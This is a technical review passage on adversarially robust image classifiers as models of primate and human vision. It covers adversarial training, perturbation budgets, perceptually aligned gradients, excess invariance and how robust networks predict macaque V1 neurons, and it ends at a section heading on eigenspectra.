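# Adversarially robust vision models as models of human and primate perception

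## Background: adversarial training and the comparison of networks with vision

An adversarially robust vision model is a neural network that still classifies images correctly after someone has altered them slightly to make it fail. Engineers built the first ones for security reasons. Neuroscientists became interested because image-recognition networks are also used as models of how primates recognise objects, and ordinary networks fail on the altered images in ways that have no obvious counterpart in people. A network without those failures might be a better model of vision. Researchers have tested that idea on monkey neurons, human brain scans and people's judgements, and the results depend a good deal on the test.

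### Image classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier maps pixel values to labels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for neural networks, has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, so the input is a list of 150,528 numbers. Image files usually store each number as an integer from 0 to 255, and researchers often rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1. The network passes the list through a stack of layers. In a typical layer, each unit takes a weighted sum of outputs from the layer below and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The last layer produces one score per category, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

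Training repeatedly makes small changes to a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network assigns little probability to the right label. The usual training set is ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories.

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image x and a wrong label, then searched for the smallest change r that would make the network assign that label to x + r while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. They found an approximate solution for every image they tried. On AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, the average change was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, or about 1.7 of 255 brightness levels. AlexNet labelled every altered image in their illustration an ostrich.

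Random noise of that size has almost no effect. In Szegedy and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, the adversarial change reduced accuracy to zero. Noise about sixteen times as large reduced it only to a half, and by then the digits were hardly readable. Networks with different settings, or trained on a separate set of images, often made mistakes on the same altered digits. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that this vulnerability arises mainly because these networks are close to linear. In a linear function of 150,528 inputs, tiny changes to each input, all in the harmful direction, add up to a large change in the output.

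This is awkward for anyone who uses such networks as models of vision. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, point out that some of these networks are the leading models of object recognition in the primate brain, yet people are at most weakly sensitive to the changes that make the networks misclassify images. Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, take the mismatch as a sign that people and networks rely on different image features, even when they give the same answers on ordinary photographs.

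This argument has a gap, though. An attacker with access to a network's internals can compute which change to an image will most impair its performance. Gaziv and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can do this to a person. If changes designed against a network don't fool people, then people don't share that network's weaknesses, but they may still have weaknesses of their own.

### Adversarial training

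Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the objective that most later work on adversarial training follows:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the alteration and L for the loss. The inner part is a search for the alteration within the perturbation budget ε that raises the loss most. The outer part is a search for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the training images. Ordinary training is the special case ε = 0.

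No formula gives the inner maximum, so the computer searches for it by projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss when the thing it changes is the image:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π projects the image back into the budget whenever a step moves it outside.

Mądry and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten categories, and let the search change each value in an image by up to 8 brightness levels. If one of the 3,072 values in a picture of a dog is 120, the search can set it anywhere from 112 to 128, starting at a random point in that range, say 123. At each step, the computer uses the current image to work out whether raising each value would raise or lower the loss, then moves the value 2 levels in the direction that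 raises the loss. If that direction is upward every time, the value goes from 123 to 125, then 127, then 129, which is over the limit, so the projection sets it back to 128. Training used seven such steps per image.

The weights change only after this search. The network receives the altered dog image with its original label, "dog", and an ordinary training update lowers the loss on that pair. When the same photograph comes up again, the weights have changed and the old alteration is probably no longer the worst one, so the search starts again. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, updating on the one altered image also lowers the worst-case loss, even though the worst case shifts with the weights, provided the search has found the true maximum. Real networks violate both conditions, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

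Adversarial training reduced accuracy on unaltered images. A wide network that reached 95.2% on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training reached 87.3% after adversarial training, and 45.8% when a 20-step attack altered the test images. The results also depended on the size of the network and the quality of the attack used in training. Small networks trained against the strong attack on handwritten digits sometimes assigned the same label to every image. Networks trained with a one-step attack at a large budget learned to classify the peculiar images that this attack produces but had no defence against PGD.

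The adversarial training objective favors outputs that stay stable under small changes to the input. It doesn't refer to people or brains, so any resemblance to human vision is a by-product of training for stability.

### Measuring the size of a change

The meaning of the budget ε depends on how δ is measured. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget lets every value change by up to ε at once. An ℓ2 budget allows small changes everywhere or large changes in a few places. On the 0-to-1 scale, an ℓ2 budget of 3 is enough to turn three black pixels white (nine values, each changing by 1) if the rest of the picture stays the same.

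An ℓ2 budget ε spread evenly over n values changes each value by ε/√n. For a 224×224×3 image, √n is about 388, so a budget of 3 changes each value by 3/388, or about 2 of 255 brightness levels. Conversely, an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 388 × 4/255, or about 6.1.

| Change to a 224×224×3 image | ℓ2 size | Brightness levels per value, if even |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255 | up to 0.76 | 0.5 |
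| ℓ2 budget of 3 | 3 | 2 |
| ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 | up to 6.1 | 4 |
| ℓ2 budget of 10 | 10 | 6.6 |
| ℓ2 budget of 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Typical distance between two ImageNet photographs | about 130 | 85 |
| All black to all white | 388 | 255 |

Gaziv and colleagues estimated the distance between photographs. They also estimated that people's object recognition withstands *random* changes of about 30 in size.

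Studies usually involve two budgets, and confusing them causes misunderstanding. The training budget limits how much images were altered while the network was learning. The test budget limits how much an experimenter later alters images, whether to attack the network or to show to people. Gaziv and colleagues trained networks at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10, then used them to make images with changes of up to 50. Training a network at a budget of 3 guarantees nothing about its behaviour at 30. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, accuracy on handwritten digits dropped sharply when the test budget slightly exceeded the training budget.

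The label "robust" therefore covers quite different networks. Kong and colleagues compared macaque neurons in detail with a robust ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, and a smaller robust ResNet-18. The ResNet-50 was trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and the ResNet-18 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255. According to the table above, the image changes used to train the ResNet-18 were at most a quarter as large in ℓ2 norm.

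### How robust current networks are

Researchers report two accuracies for a robust network. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack has altered each image by no more than a stated amount. The standard attack is AutoAttack, a set of four methods, some of which use the network's gradients and one of which only queries its outputs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

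Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, report the accuracy of 21 of the stronger robust ImageNet classifiers on one sample of 1,000 images, and also compare these classifiers with human judgements. Accuracy on clean images runs from 69.6% to 79.7%. Under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which allows each pixel value to change by at most 4 brightness levels, it runs from 38.8% to 62.3%. The best of the 21, a Swin-L transformer with about 197 million weights, has the highest accuracy in both conditions, and the attack lowers its accuracy by about 17 percentage points. A standard network scores close to zero at this budget, so the progress is large, but even the best of these classifiers is still far from stable.

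These scores are upper limits, because a better attack can only lower them. A robust ResNet-101 in the same table scores 46.5% under a plain 100-step PGD attack and 42.2% under AutoAttack.

The leaderboard also lags somewhat behind the best published results. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys its 30 ImageNet entries and reports that the newest model dates from 2024 and the top robust accuracy is 62.1%. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, had already reached 71.0% under AutoAttack at the same budget, with 83.9% clean accuracy, by training a billion-weight network on more than a billion captioned images from the web. Robust models still usually have lower clean accuracy. Bunzel finds that the clean accuracy of the 30 leaderboard models is on average 8.5 percentage points below that of the same architectures with ordinary training, but took the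 ordinary figures from published sources and did not retrain the networks under matched conditions.

Comparisons with brains have often used smaller networks because adversarial training takes so much computation. It requires a separate search for an adversarial perturbation for every training image, and Wang and colleagues cite estimates that it takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. Gaziv and colleagues took about eight days on four A100 processors to train one robust ResNet-50. A finding about a ResNet-50 may not hold for a network with twenty times the weights and far higher robust accuracy.

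### The ventral stream and how researchers record from it

These networks are supposed to model the ventral stream, the chain of brain areas that supports object recognition in primates. Signals from the eyes reach the cortex at V1, the primary visual cortex, and pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. The real wiring also has shortcuts and a great deal of feedback. A V1 neuron typically responds to an edge or grating of a certain orientation and fineness in one small patch of the visual field. Further along, neurons respond to larger patches and more complicated shapes. Many IT neurons respond to particular objects or object parts, such as faces, and keep responding when the object moves or changes size.

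A convolutional network has a roughly similar layout. Its early layers apply small local filters, and its later layers combine their outputs over wider and wider areas. Researchers therefore often compare early layers with V1 and late ones with IT.

Most of the fine-grained recordings come from macaque monkeys. Electrodes in the cortex pick up the electrical pulses of single neurons or small clusters while the animal looks at images. The timing is precise, but one experiment covers at most a few hundred of many millions of neurons, and the surgery makes the method impractical in healthy people. Human data come mainly from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. An fMRI scan covers the whole brain, but each data point pools the activity of perhaps hundreds of thousands of neurons over several seconds, so a network could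 match these averages without matching the individual neurons.

### Encoding models and noise ceilings

No unit in a network corresponds to a particular neuron in a given monkey, so researchers usually compare the two with an encoding model. This consists of a network layer and a fitted readout that predicts how a neuron, or a small piece of cortex, responds to an image. If φ(x) is the layer's activity on image x, the predicted response is w·φ(x) + b, a weighted sum plus a constant. The experimenter records the animal's responses to a set of images, runs the same images through the network, and fits w and b on some of them. The layer's neural predictivity is how well the model predicts responses to the remaining images.

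Kong and colleagues used recordings from 166 neurons in macaque V1. They predicted the neurons' responses from the units in a network layer using partial least squares, a form of regression that first reduces the many units to a few combinations that vary along with the responses. They then correlated the predicted responses with the measured ones.

The readout is linear because a flexible one could learn to recognise objects by itself, and a good score would then be weak evidence about the layer underneath. Even a linear readout can give zero weight to any unit that does not help, so a layer full of features that the brain lacks can still score well if it also has useful ones. The features that the readout ignores might be exactly the ones that make a network vulnerable to adversarial attack.

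Neurons are also noisy. The same neuron fires differently when a monkey sees the same picture twice, so even a perfect model would miss part of the measured response. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given that variability, and experimenters estimate it from repeated presentations. If a neuron's average responses in two halves of the repeats correlate at 0.6, the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), gives a reliability of 0.75 for the average over all repeats. A perfect model would correlate with that average at √0.75, or about 0.87, so a model with a raw correlation of 0.52 gets a corrected score of 0.52/0.87, or about 0.60. For very noisy neurons, the divisor is small and uncertain, which makes the corrected score unreliable.

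A model's agreement with human judgements also has a ceiling, because people disagree with one another. Reznik and colleagues had ten people sort each of 1,008 synthetic images into one of two categories. They estimated a lower bound of 85.9% for the ceiling by predicting each person's choice from the majority of the other nine, and an upper bound of 88.1% by including that person's own vote in the majority. A model that matched 86% of individual choices on those images would be doing about as well as other people do.

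### What "closer to human vision" can mean

Researchers have meant at least five different things by the claim that robust networks are closer to human or primate vision. Most studies test one or two of them, and a network that succeeds on one may fail on another.

A network may give the *same responses* as neurons. Neural predictivity tests this by measuring how well the network's activity predicts the activity of neurons on a set of images, usually natural photographs. The test is weak because its result depends on the images. Photographs vary much more in some ways than in others, so a layer can match a neuron closely across thousands of photographs and still react strongly to a faint pattern that photographs rarely contain. Adversarial examples exploit such patterns.

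A network has the *same sensitivities* as a neuron or a person if the small alterations to a given image that most change the network's response also most change the neuron's response or the person's judgement. To test this, an experimenter has to use the network to choose an alteration, make the new image, and measure its effect on the animal or the person. Methods that drive neurons with synthetic images work this way, and so do experiments that try to alter what people report seeing.

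A network and an observer would have the *same invariances* if they ignored the same changes to an image. A model that registers only the average brightness of each quarter of an image, for example, cannot tell a face from a grey smear with the same four averages, but a person can at once. These changes may be far larger in pixel terms than any training budget allows, so a network can be stable under every small change and still fail to distinguish two images that look nothing alike to people. To find such pairs, researchers construct images that produce nearly the same activity inside a model as a natural image does, then ask people whether they recognise them.

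Whether a network makes the same decisions as a person depends on where it places the boundaries between categories. Adversarial training constrains those boundaries only near the training images. The training objective never applies to many of the possible images between a typical dog and a typical cat, so two networks with equal robust accuracy can classify them differently. Ordinary test photographs reveal little about these differences because any good classifier labels most of them correctly. Images that two models confidently label differently are more informative, because at most one of the models can match the human answer.

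Finally, networks and people can be compared on whether they make the same errors. Two observers who each get 80% of a set of images right will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Error consistency is the agreement beyond that level. A network that fails on the same blurred and cluttered pictures as people probably finds the same things difficult, while one that fails on different pictures has reached its 80% in some other way, whatever its robust accuracy.

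## Why robustness might produce human-like features, and where the argument stops

The idea that robust networks might use human-like features came from looking at their gradients. An input gradient measures how fast the network's loss changes as each pixel value rises. Displayed as an image, it shows which pixels most affect the classification. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues plotted input gradients for networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. The gradients of standard networks looked like noise, while those of robust networks followed the edges and outlines of the object, even though the values had only been clipped and rescaled.

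The same experiments also used PGD to search for the image with the highest loss within a distance of a test photograph much larger than the training budget. For a standard network, the result looked like the same photograph with noise on top. For a robust network, it often looked like an object of another class. This property is called perceptually aligned gradients. Tsipras and colleagues described their experiments as exploratory, but Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same property using randomised smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over many copies of an image with random noise added. Their underlying network had trained on noisy photographs and not on adversarial examples, so the property isn't peculiar to adversarial training. Their images were far from perfect, though. For example,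 one meant to show a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, looked at a network's representation R(x), the activity of the last layer before the class scores. In a ResNet-50 this layer has only 2,048 units, so many different images must share nearly the same representation. They took a source image x₁ and a target image x₂, and searched for the change δ that minimises

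$$\|R(x_1+\delta)-R(x_2)\|_2$$

This procedure is called representation inversion. With a standard network, the search produced images that still looked like the source but had almost the same representation as the target. With a robust network, the final image looked like the target. When the size of δ was limited, the search could not closely match the target's representation in the robust network until the limit was far larger than the training budget. Inversion also worked for photographs from categories absent from the training set. Training on tiny changes somehow affected the network's behaviour on images far from any training photograph.

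### A model with one strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues also proposed a small mathematical model of how adversarial training changes what a classifier learns. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a list of features. Suppose there are 10,001 of them:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } 0.95\\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{10001}\sim\mathcal N(0.03\,y,\;1)$$

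The sign of the strong feature, x₁, matches the label 95% of the time. The sign of each weak feature matches only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Its mean is three standard deviations from zero, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will therefore rely mainly on the weak features.

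Now an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. If y is +1, the attacker lowers each weak feature by 0.06, which moves the mean of the average from 0.03 to −0.03. The strong feature falls from 1 to 0.94 and stays positive.

| Classifier uses | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, ℓ∞ change of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Average of 10,000 weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
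| The strong feature | 95% | 95% |

Adversarial training at a budget of 0.06 leaves only the strong feature, because the worst-case change makes each weak feature point to the wrong label on average, so any weight on it raises the loss. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for a linear classifier when the 10,000 weak features have a slightly higher mean, at least 0.04, but the same reasoning applies at 0.03. At a budget of 0.01, by contrast, the average of the weak features would keep a worst-case mean of 0.02y and would still be right 97.7% of the time, more often than the strong feature, so the trained classifier would still use them.

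No classifier can combine the table's best clean accuracy with its best robust accuracy. The strong feature has the wrong sign in 5% of cases. A classifier with 99% accuracy errs on only 1% of all cases, so it must get at least four-fifths of that 5% right, and it can do so only by following the weak features. An attacker can reverse the weak features to make an ordinary case look just like one of these misleading cases with the opposite label. The classifier then gives the wrong answer at least four times out of five, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. The lower clean accuracy of real robust networks may have a similar cause.

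In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that photographs contain weak features like these. They called them non-robust features, meaning patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. They altered images so that a network misclassified them, relabelled each image with the network's wrong answer, and trained a new network on the result. The whole training set looked mislabelled to a person, yet what the new network learned carried over to ordinary test images with correct labels.

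Later work has narrowed this explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful in general, arguing that a generally useful feature should be enough to learn a good representation from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit only blind spots in one network's weights and don't add or remove any feature of the data. The toy model has no counterpart to these bugs, so it can explain at most part of what adversarial training changes.

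### From strong features to features people use

In the toy model, a feature is "strong" if the classes differ on it by much more than the attacker can change it, a definition that doesn't involve human perception. To connect strong features to human perception, Tsipras and colleagues and Engstrom and colleagues both add the premise that people are insensitive to every change within the training budget. A network that is also insensitive to those changes then shares some of people's invariances.

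A robust network can share an invariance with people without using the same features. For example, two observers might both ignore faint noise, even though one recognises cows by their shape and the other by the grass. Concluding that a robust network uses human features requires a stronger premise, that among the patterns that survive training at a given perturbation budget, the ones that best predict the labels are the ones people use. Whether this is true depends on the dataset.

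*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The number of bright pixels in an image predicts fairly well whether the digit is an 8, even after changes of 0.4 to every pixel on the 0-to-1 scale. This makes it a strong feature by the toy model's standard, but people don't recognize digits by counting bright pixels. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) studies linear regression with core features and spurious ones whose correlation with the label may change in new data. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget increased reliance on the spurious features. With an ℓ∞ budget, this happened only when the spurious features were larger in scale than the core ones. A background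 that fills most of a photograph could plausibly meet that condition.

### The off-manifold account

The toy model doesn't explain why gradients should look like objects. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation based on the geometry of photographs. Most lists of 150,528 pixel values look like noise. Srinivas and colleagues assume that natural images lie on a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. A small step along the surface from a photograph of a dog leads to another plausible photograph, perhaps with a slightly longer ear, whereas a small step at right angles to the surface adds a kind of faint pattern that photographs don't contain.

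Let f(x) be the network's output for one class, u a small random change, and P the projection onto the directions that run along the surface at x. The part of u at right angles to the surface is u_off. Two ratios then describe the network at x:

$$\rho_1=\frac{\mathbb E\,[f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)]^2}{\mathbb E\,[f(x+u)-f(x)]^2}\qquad\quad \rho_2=\frac{\|\nabla f(x)-P\,\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

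A low ρ₁ means that off-manifold changes account for little of the network's sensitivity. A low ρ₂ means that the gradient points almost entirely along the surface. For very small random changes with equal variance in every direction, the two ratios are equal, because the output changes by approximately the product of the gradient and u. For example, if the gradient has a component of length 3 along the surface and one of length 4 away from it, both ratios are 16/25, or 0.64, and a picture of the gradient is mostly meaningless pattern. If training reduces the component away from the surface to 0.5 and leaves the other unchanged, both ratios fall to 0.25/9.25, or about 0.03, and the gradient consists almost entirely of changes that lead from one plausible image to another.

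The equality is a theorem, but the claim that robust training lowers the ratios is empirical. It is also slightly surprising, since the perturbation budget in training treats all directions alike. The informal argument for it is that the network has to stay sensitive to changes along the surface to tell photographs apart, so the classification loss counteracts the pressure for stability in those directions. There are no training photographs away from the surface, so nothing counteracts that pressure there.

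To test the claim, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using several robust training methods at many strengths. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and added noise along the surface or at right angles to it. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to noise off the surface than along it. As robust training grew stronger, sensitivity off the surface fell steadily while sensitivity along it stayed about the same. Past a certain strength, sensitivity along the surface fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply.

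They also scored how natural the classifier's gradients looked by comparing them with estimates from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The diffusion model estimates the direction in which an image would become more typical of the data. They measured how similar the gradients were to that direction with LPIPS, a standard measure of perceptual similarity. On CIFAR-10, similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate strength and then declined. This is indirect evidence about how the gradients look to people, because LPIPS is computed from the activity of a standard network, AlexNet.

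This leaves open which plausible changes the gradient contains. Srinivas and colleagues divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which carries none. They prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier, one that knows the exact probability of every class, contain only signal. In a test on digits with a letter "A" added to every image, a robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was larger than in a standard network. But this definition of signal is statistical, so grass counts as signal if it predicts cows in the training set. They note that in datasets with many varied classes, backgrounds may be informative and there may be no distractor. So the off-manifold account gives a good reason for gradients to look like parts of photographs, but it doesn't supply the missing premise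 about people.

Other work mostly supports the link between gradients and robustness. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) trained networks directly for aligned gradients instead of for robustness, and the networks became considerably more robust, as one would expect if alignment and off-manifold robustness are two descriptions of the same thing. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) found that the size of the gradient at each pixel correlated with the edges in the image at about +0.56 in robust networks and −0.45 in standard ones. Training gradients to follow edges also improved robustness, even though the method constrained their direction but not their size. Edges are very simple image features, so gradients can apparently become much more "aligned" without containing anything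 specific to objects.

### Excess sensitivity and excess invariance

The discussion so far covers networks that respond to changes they should ignore. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that networks also ignore changes that matter.

Sets make the difference clear. Take a photograph x. Let H be the set of all images to which people give the same label as x, and M the set of all images to which the network does. Excess sensitivity produces the images in H but not in M. Excess invariance produces those in M but not in H. Adversarial training takes the ball of images within ε of x and pushes the whole ball into M. If the ball lies inside H, this removes excess sensitivity within the ball. It puts no direct limit on how far M extends beyond H elsewhere. (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal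 divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, use similar sets to explain model metamers, which form a smaller set inside M.)

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a goldfinch. They made one version by pasting a pineapple over the bird, which changed the image by 19 in ℓ2 norm, and another by adding random noise with the same norm. The table shows two more cases.

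| Image | ℓ2 distance from the photograph | People's label | Label enforced by training at ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph plus a faint adversarial pattern | 3 | goldfinch | goldfinch |
| Photograph plus random noise | 19 | goldfinch | none |
| Photograph with a pineapple over the bird | 19 | pineapple | none |
| Pure random noise | over 100 | no object | none |

With a budget of 20, training would enforce the label "goldfinch" for both the noisy photograph and the pineapple, though it is correct only for the photograph. No ℓ2 budget can treat both images correctly because they are equally far from the original. A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as solving the classification task. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one could classify any image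 correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

The researchers measured the trade-off on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the closest training image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed the digit's pixels by at most 0.3 or 0.4 each to bring it closer to that image. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the images. With a limit of 0.4, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones.

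The robust networks did worse than a standard network on the images that had changed people's answers. At a limit of 0.3, the standard network matched people's new label on 33% of these images, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 matched it on none. Higher training budgets gave lower agreement, and even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than the standard one. One defence came with a proof that it would keep the correct label for 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4, but it matched people's labels on 12% of the handmade images. The proof was sound, but it defined the correct label as that of the original digit, even when the change made people see a different digit.

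A change of 0.4 per pixel is about 25 times the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, so these results don't show that ImageNet networks have already reached the point where robustness does harm. CIFAR-10 networks may have reached it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best network at the standard budget of 8/255 and asked people to label attacked images that it had misclassified. They estimate, from a small sample, that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images, which would mean that some balls of that radius extend outside H. They also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however large the networks and datasets become.

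### What happens outside the ball

The evidence is mixed for images far from the training images. Representation inversion suggests that robust training *reduces* excess invariance, since images with similar representations look alike. Tramèr and colleagues see no contradiction with their results, which concern the final label and changes of limited size. Two images can have the same label but quite different representations.

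Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, searched directly for excess invariance in the label. Their algorithm moves a source image towards a target image of another class, but removes from each step the part that would change the network's confidence in the source class. Starting from a goose, it reached an image that looks like a Scottish terrier but that a ResNet-50 still labelled a goose with very high confidence. It succeeded for every pairing of five ImageNet photographs, in both a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, though the robust network's images sometimes kept faint traces of the source. One could equally call the result an altered terrier that the network misclassifies, so the finding partly overlaps with ordinary adversarial vulnerability. However, confidence also stayed high along the entire straight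 line from the goose to the false terrier, which shows that the network's "goose" region is large and connected, and includes images that no one would call geese.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure the size of such regions in 18 CIFAR-10 networks. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. After collecting many such images, they computed the participation ratio,

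$$d=\frac{(\sum_j\lambda_j)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

where the λ's are the variances of the images along their principal directions. If the variance is spread evenly over m directions and is zero in all others, d equals m. For real photographs of one class, d was about 10. For a standard network's images it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and for the most robust networks about 250.

More robust networks thus had smaller regions, which counts in favour of adversarial training. The exact numbers need some care, because a standard network becomes confident after a very small change, so its images stay close to the noise they started from, and noise varies in every direction. Robust networks also rarely reach 90% confidence even on real photographs, so the threshold is stricter for them. Nearly all the images looked like noise to people. Some resembled a horse, a dog or a deer, but only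 in the most robust networks and only for the classes with the lowest d.

### Predictions for neurons and people

If a robust network's gradients point towards image changes that matter to vision, then changes designed with that network should alter neural responses and human judgements more than equally large changes designed with a standard network. This is the most direct prediction of the off-manifold account. If it failed, that would mean the gradients only look meaningful when displayed as pictures.

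The expected benefit for predicting responses to ordinary photographs is smaller, because an encoding model's readout can ignore non-robust features. The theory of response eigenspectra, which describes how the variance of neural responses is spread across dimensions, gives a separate reason to expect some gain. Any benefit should be greatest at an intermediate perturbation budget in training, because too small a budget leaves the weak features in place and too large a budget suppresses image changes that people care about. The benefit should appear with randomised smoothing as well as with adversarial training.

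Given the results on representation inversion, robust training should make model metamers easier to recognise, but many failures remain possible in the large regions outside the perturbation ball. Neither the toy model nor the off-manifold account predicts that robust classifiers will agree with people on images that lie between categories. Reznik and colleagues found that robust classifiers were close to chance at predicting people's choices on images designed to make those classifiers disagree.

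## Predicting brain responses to images

Neural predictivity is the easiest way to compare robust networks with brains, because researchers can run any new network on the images from old experiments. Robust networks predict V1 neurons better than standard networks do, although theory gives less reason to expect an advantage in neural predictivity than in any other comparison. The advantage is less consistent in V4 and small in IT, and it is absent when researchers compare how brains and networks separate categories.

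### Forty networks and 166 neurons in V1

Kong and colleagues analysed 166 neurons from two macaques that had viewed 1,450 natural scenes and 5,800 synthetic images for 60 milliseconds each. The synthetic images matched the statistics of natural scenes in the layers of VGG19, a standard network. They kept the 6,250 images that had been shown enough times.

Kong and colleagues compared 26 standard networks with 14 robust ones, all trained on ImageNet. The robust networks were trained with adversarial training or one of three related methods, one of which penalises large input gradients. The researchers compressed each layer's activity to at most 1,000 dimensions, fitted the partial least squares readout on three-quarters of the images and tested it on the rest. They scored each network by its best layer, usually one in the first half of the network, using the median noise-corrected correlation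 between predicted and recorded responses across the brain's neurons.

Across the 40 networks, the correlation between accuracy under adversarial attack and V1 predictivity was 0.772. It was 0.696 with ridge regression, a linear readout that penalises large weights, so the correlation doesn't depend much on the choice of readout.

The attacks in this test were tiny. The ℓ∞ test budget was 1/1020, or a quarter of one brightness level, which is smaller than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. The ℓ2 test budget was 0.15, a twentieth of the budget used to train the robust ResNet-50. Kong and colleagues chose such small budgets because larger ones would have reduced most of the networks to chance accuracy, leaving no differences between them to correlate with other measures.

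The correlation of 0.77 across 40 networks is weaker evidence than it would be if the networks were independent. Many are closely related, including several ResNets of different sizes, but the usual significance test treats them as 40 independent observations. If the networks varied less, so that all the standard ones had identical scores and all the robust ones had identical, higher scores, the correlation would be 1, but it would provide no more evidence than comparing one standard network with one robust network.

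Comparing networks with the same architecture avoids much of this problem. The robust ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 each predicted most of the neurons better than their standard counterparts. Both differences were significant at p < 0.01 when Kong and colleagues resampled the neurons. That test accounts for variation between neurons but not between training runs. However, robust networks trained at a wide range of other budgets also beat the standard ones, so a lucky training run is an unlikely explanation.

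V1 predictivity rose as the ℓ2 training budget increased from zero to 0.5, then levelled off. A budget of 0.5 is very small. Spread evenly across the image, it changes each pixel value by about a third of a brightness level. Training with much larger budgets makes a network far more robust, but no better as a model of V1.

### The eigenspectrum explanation

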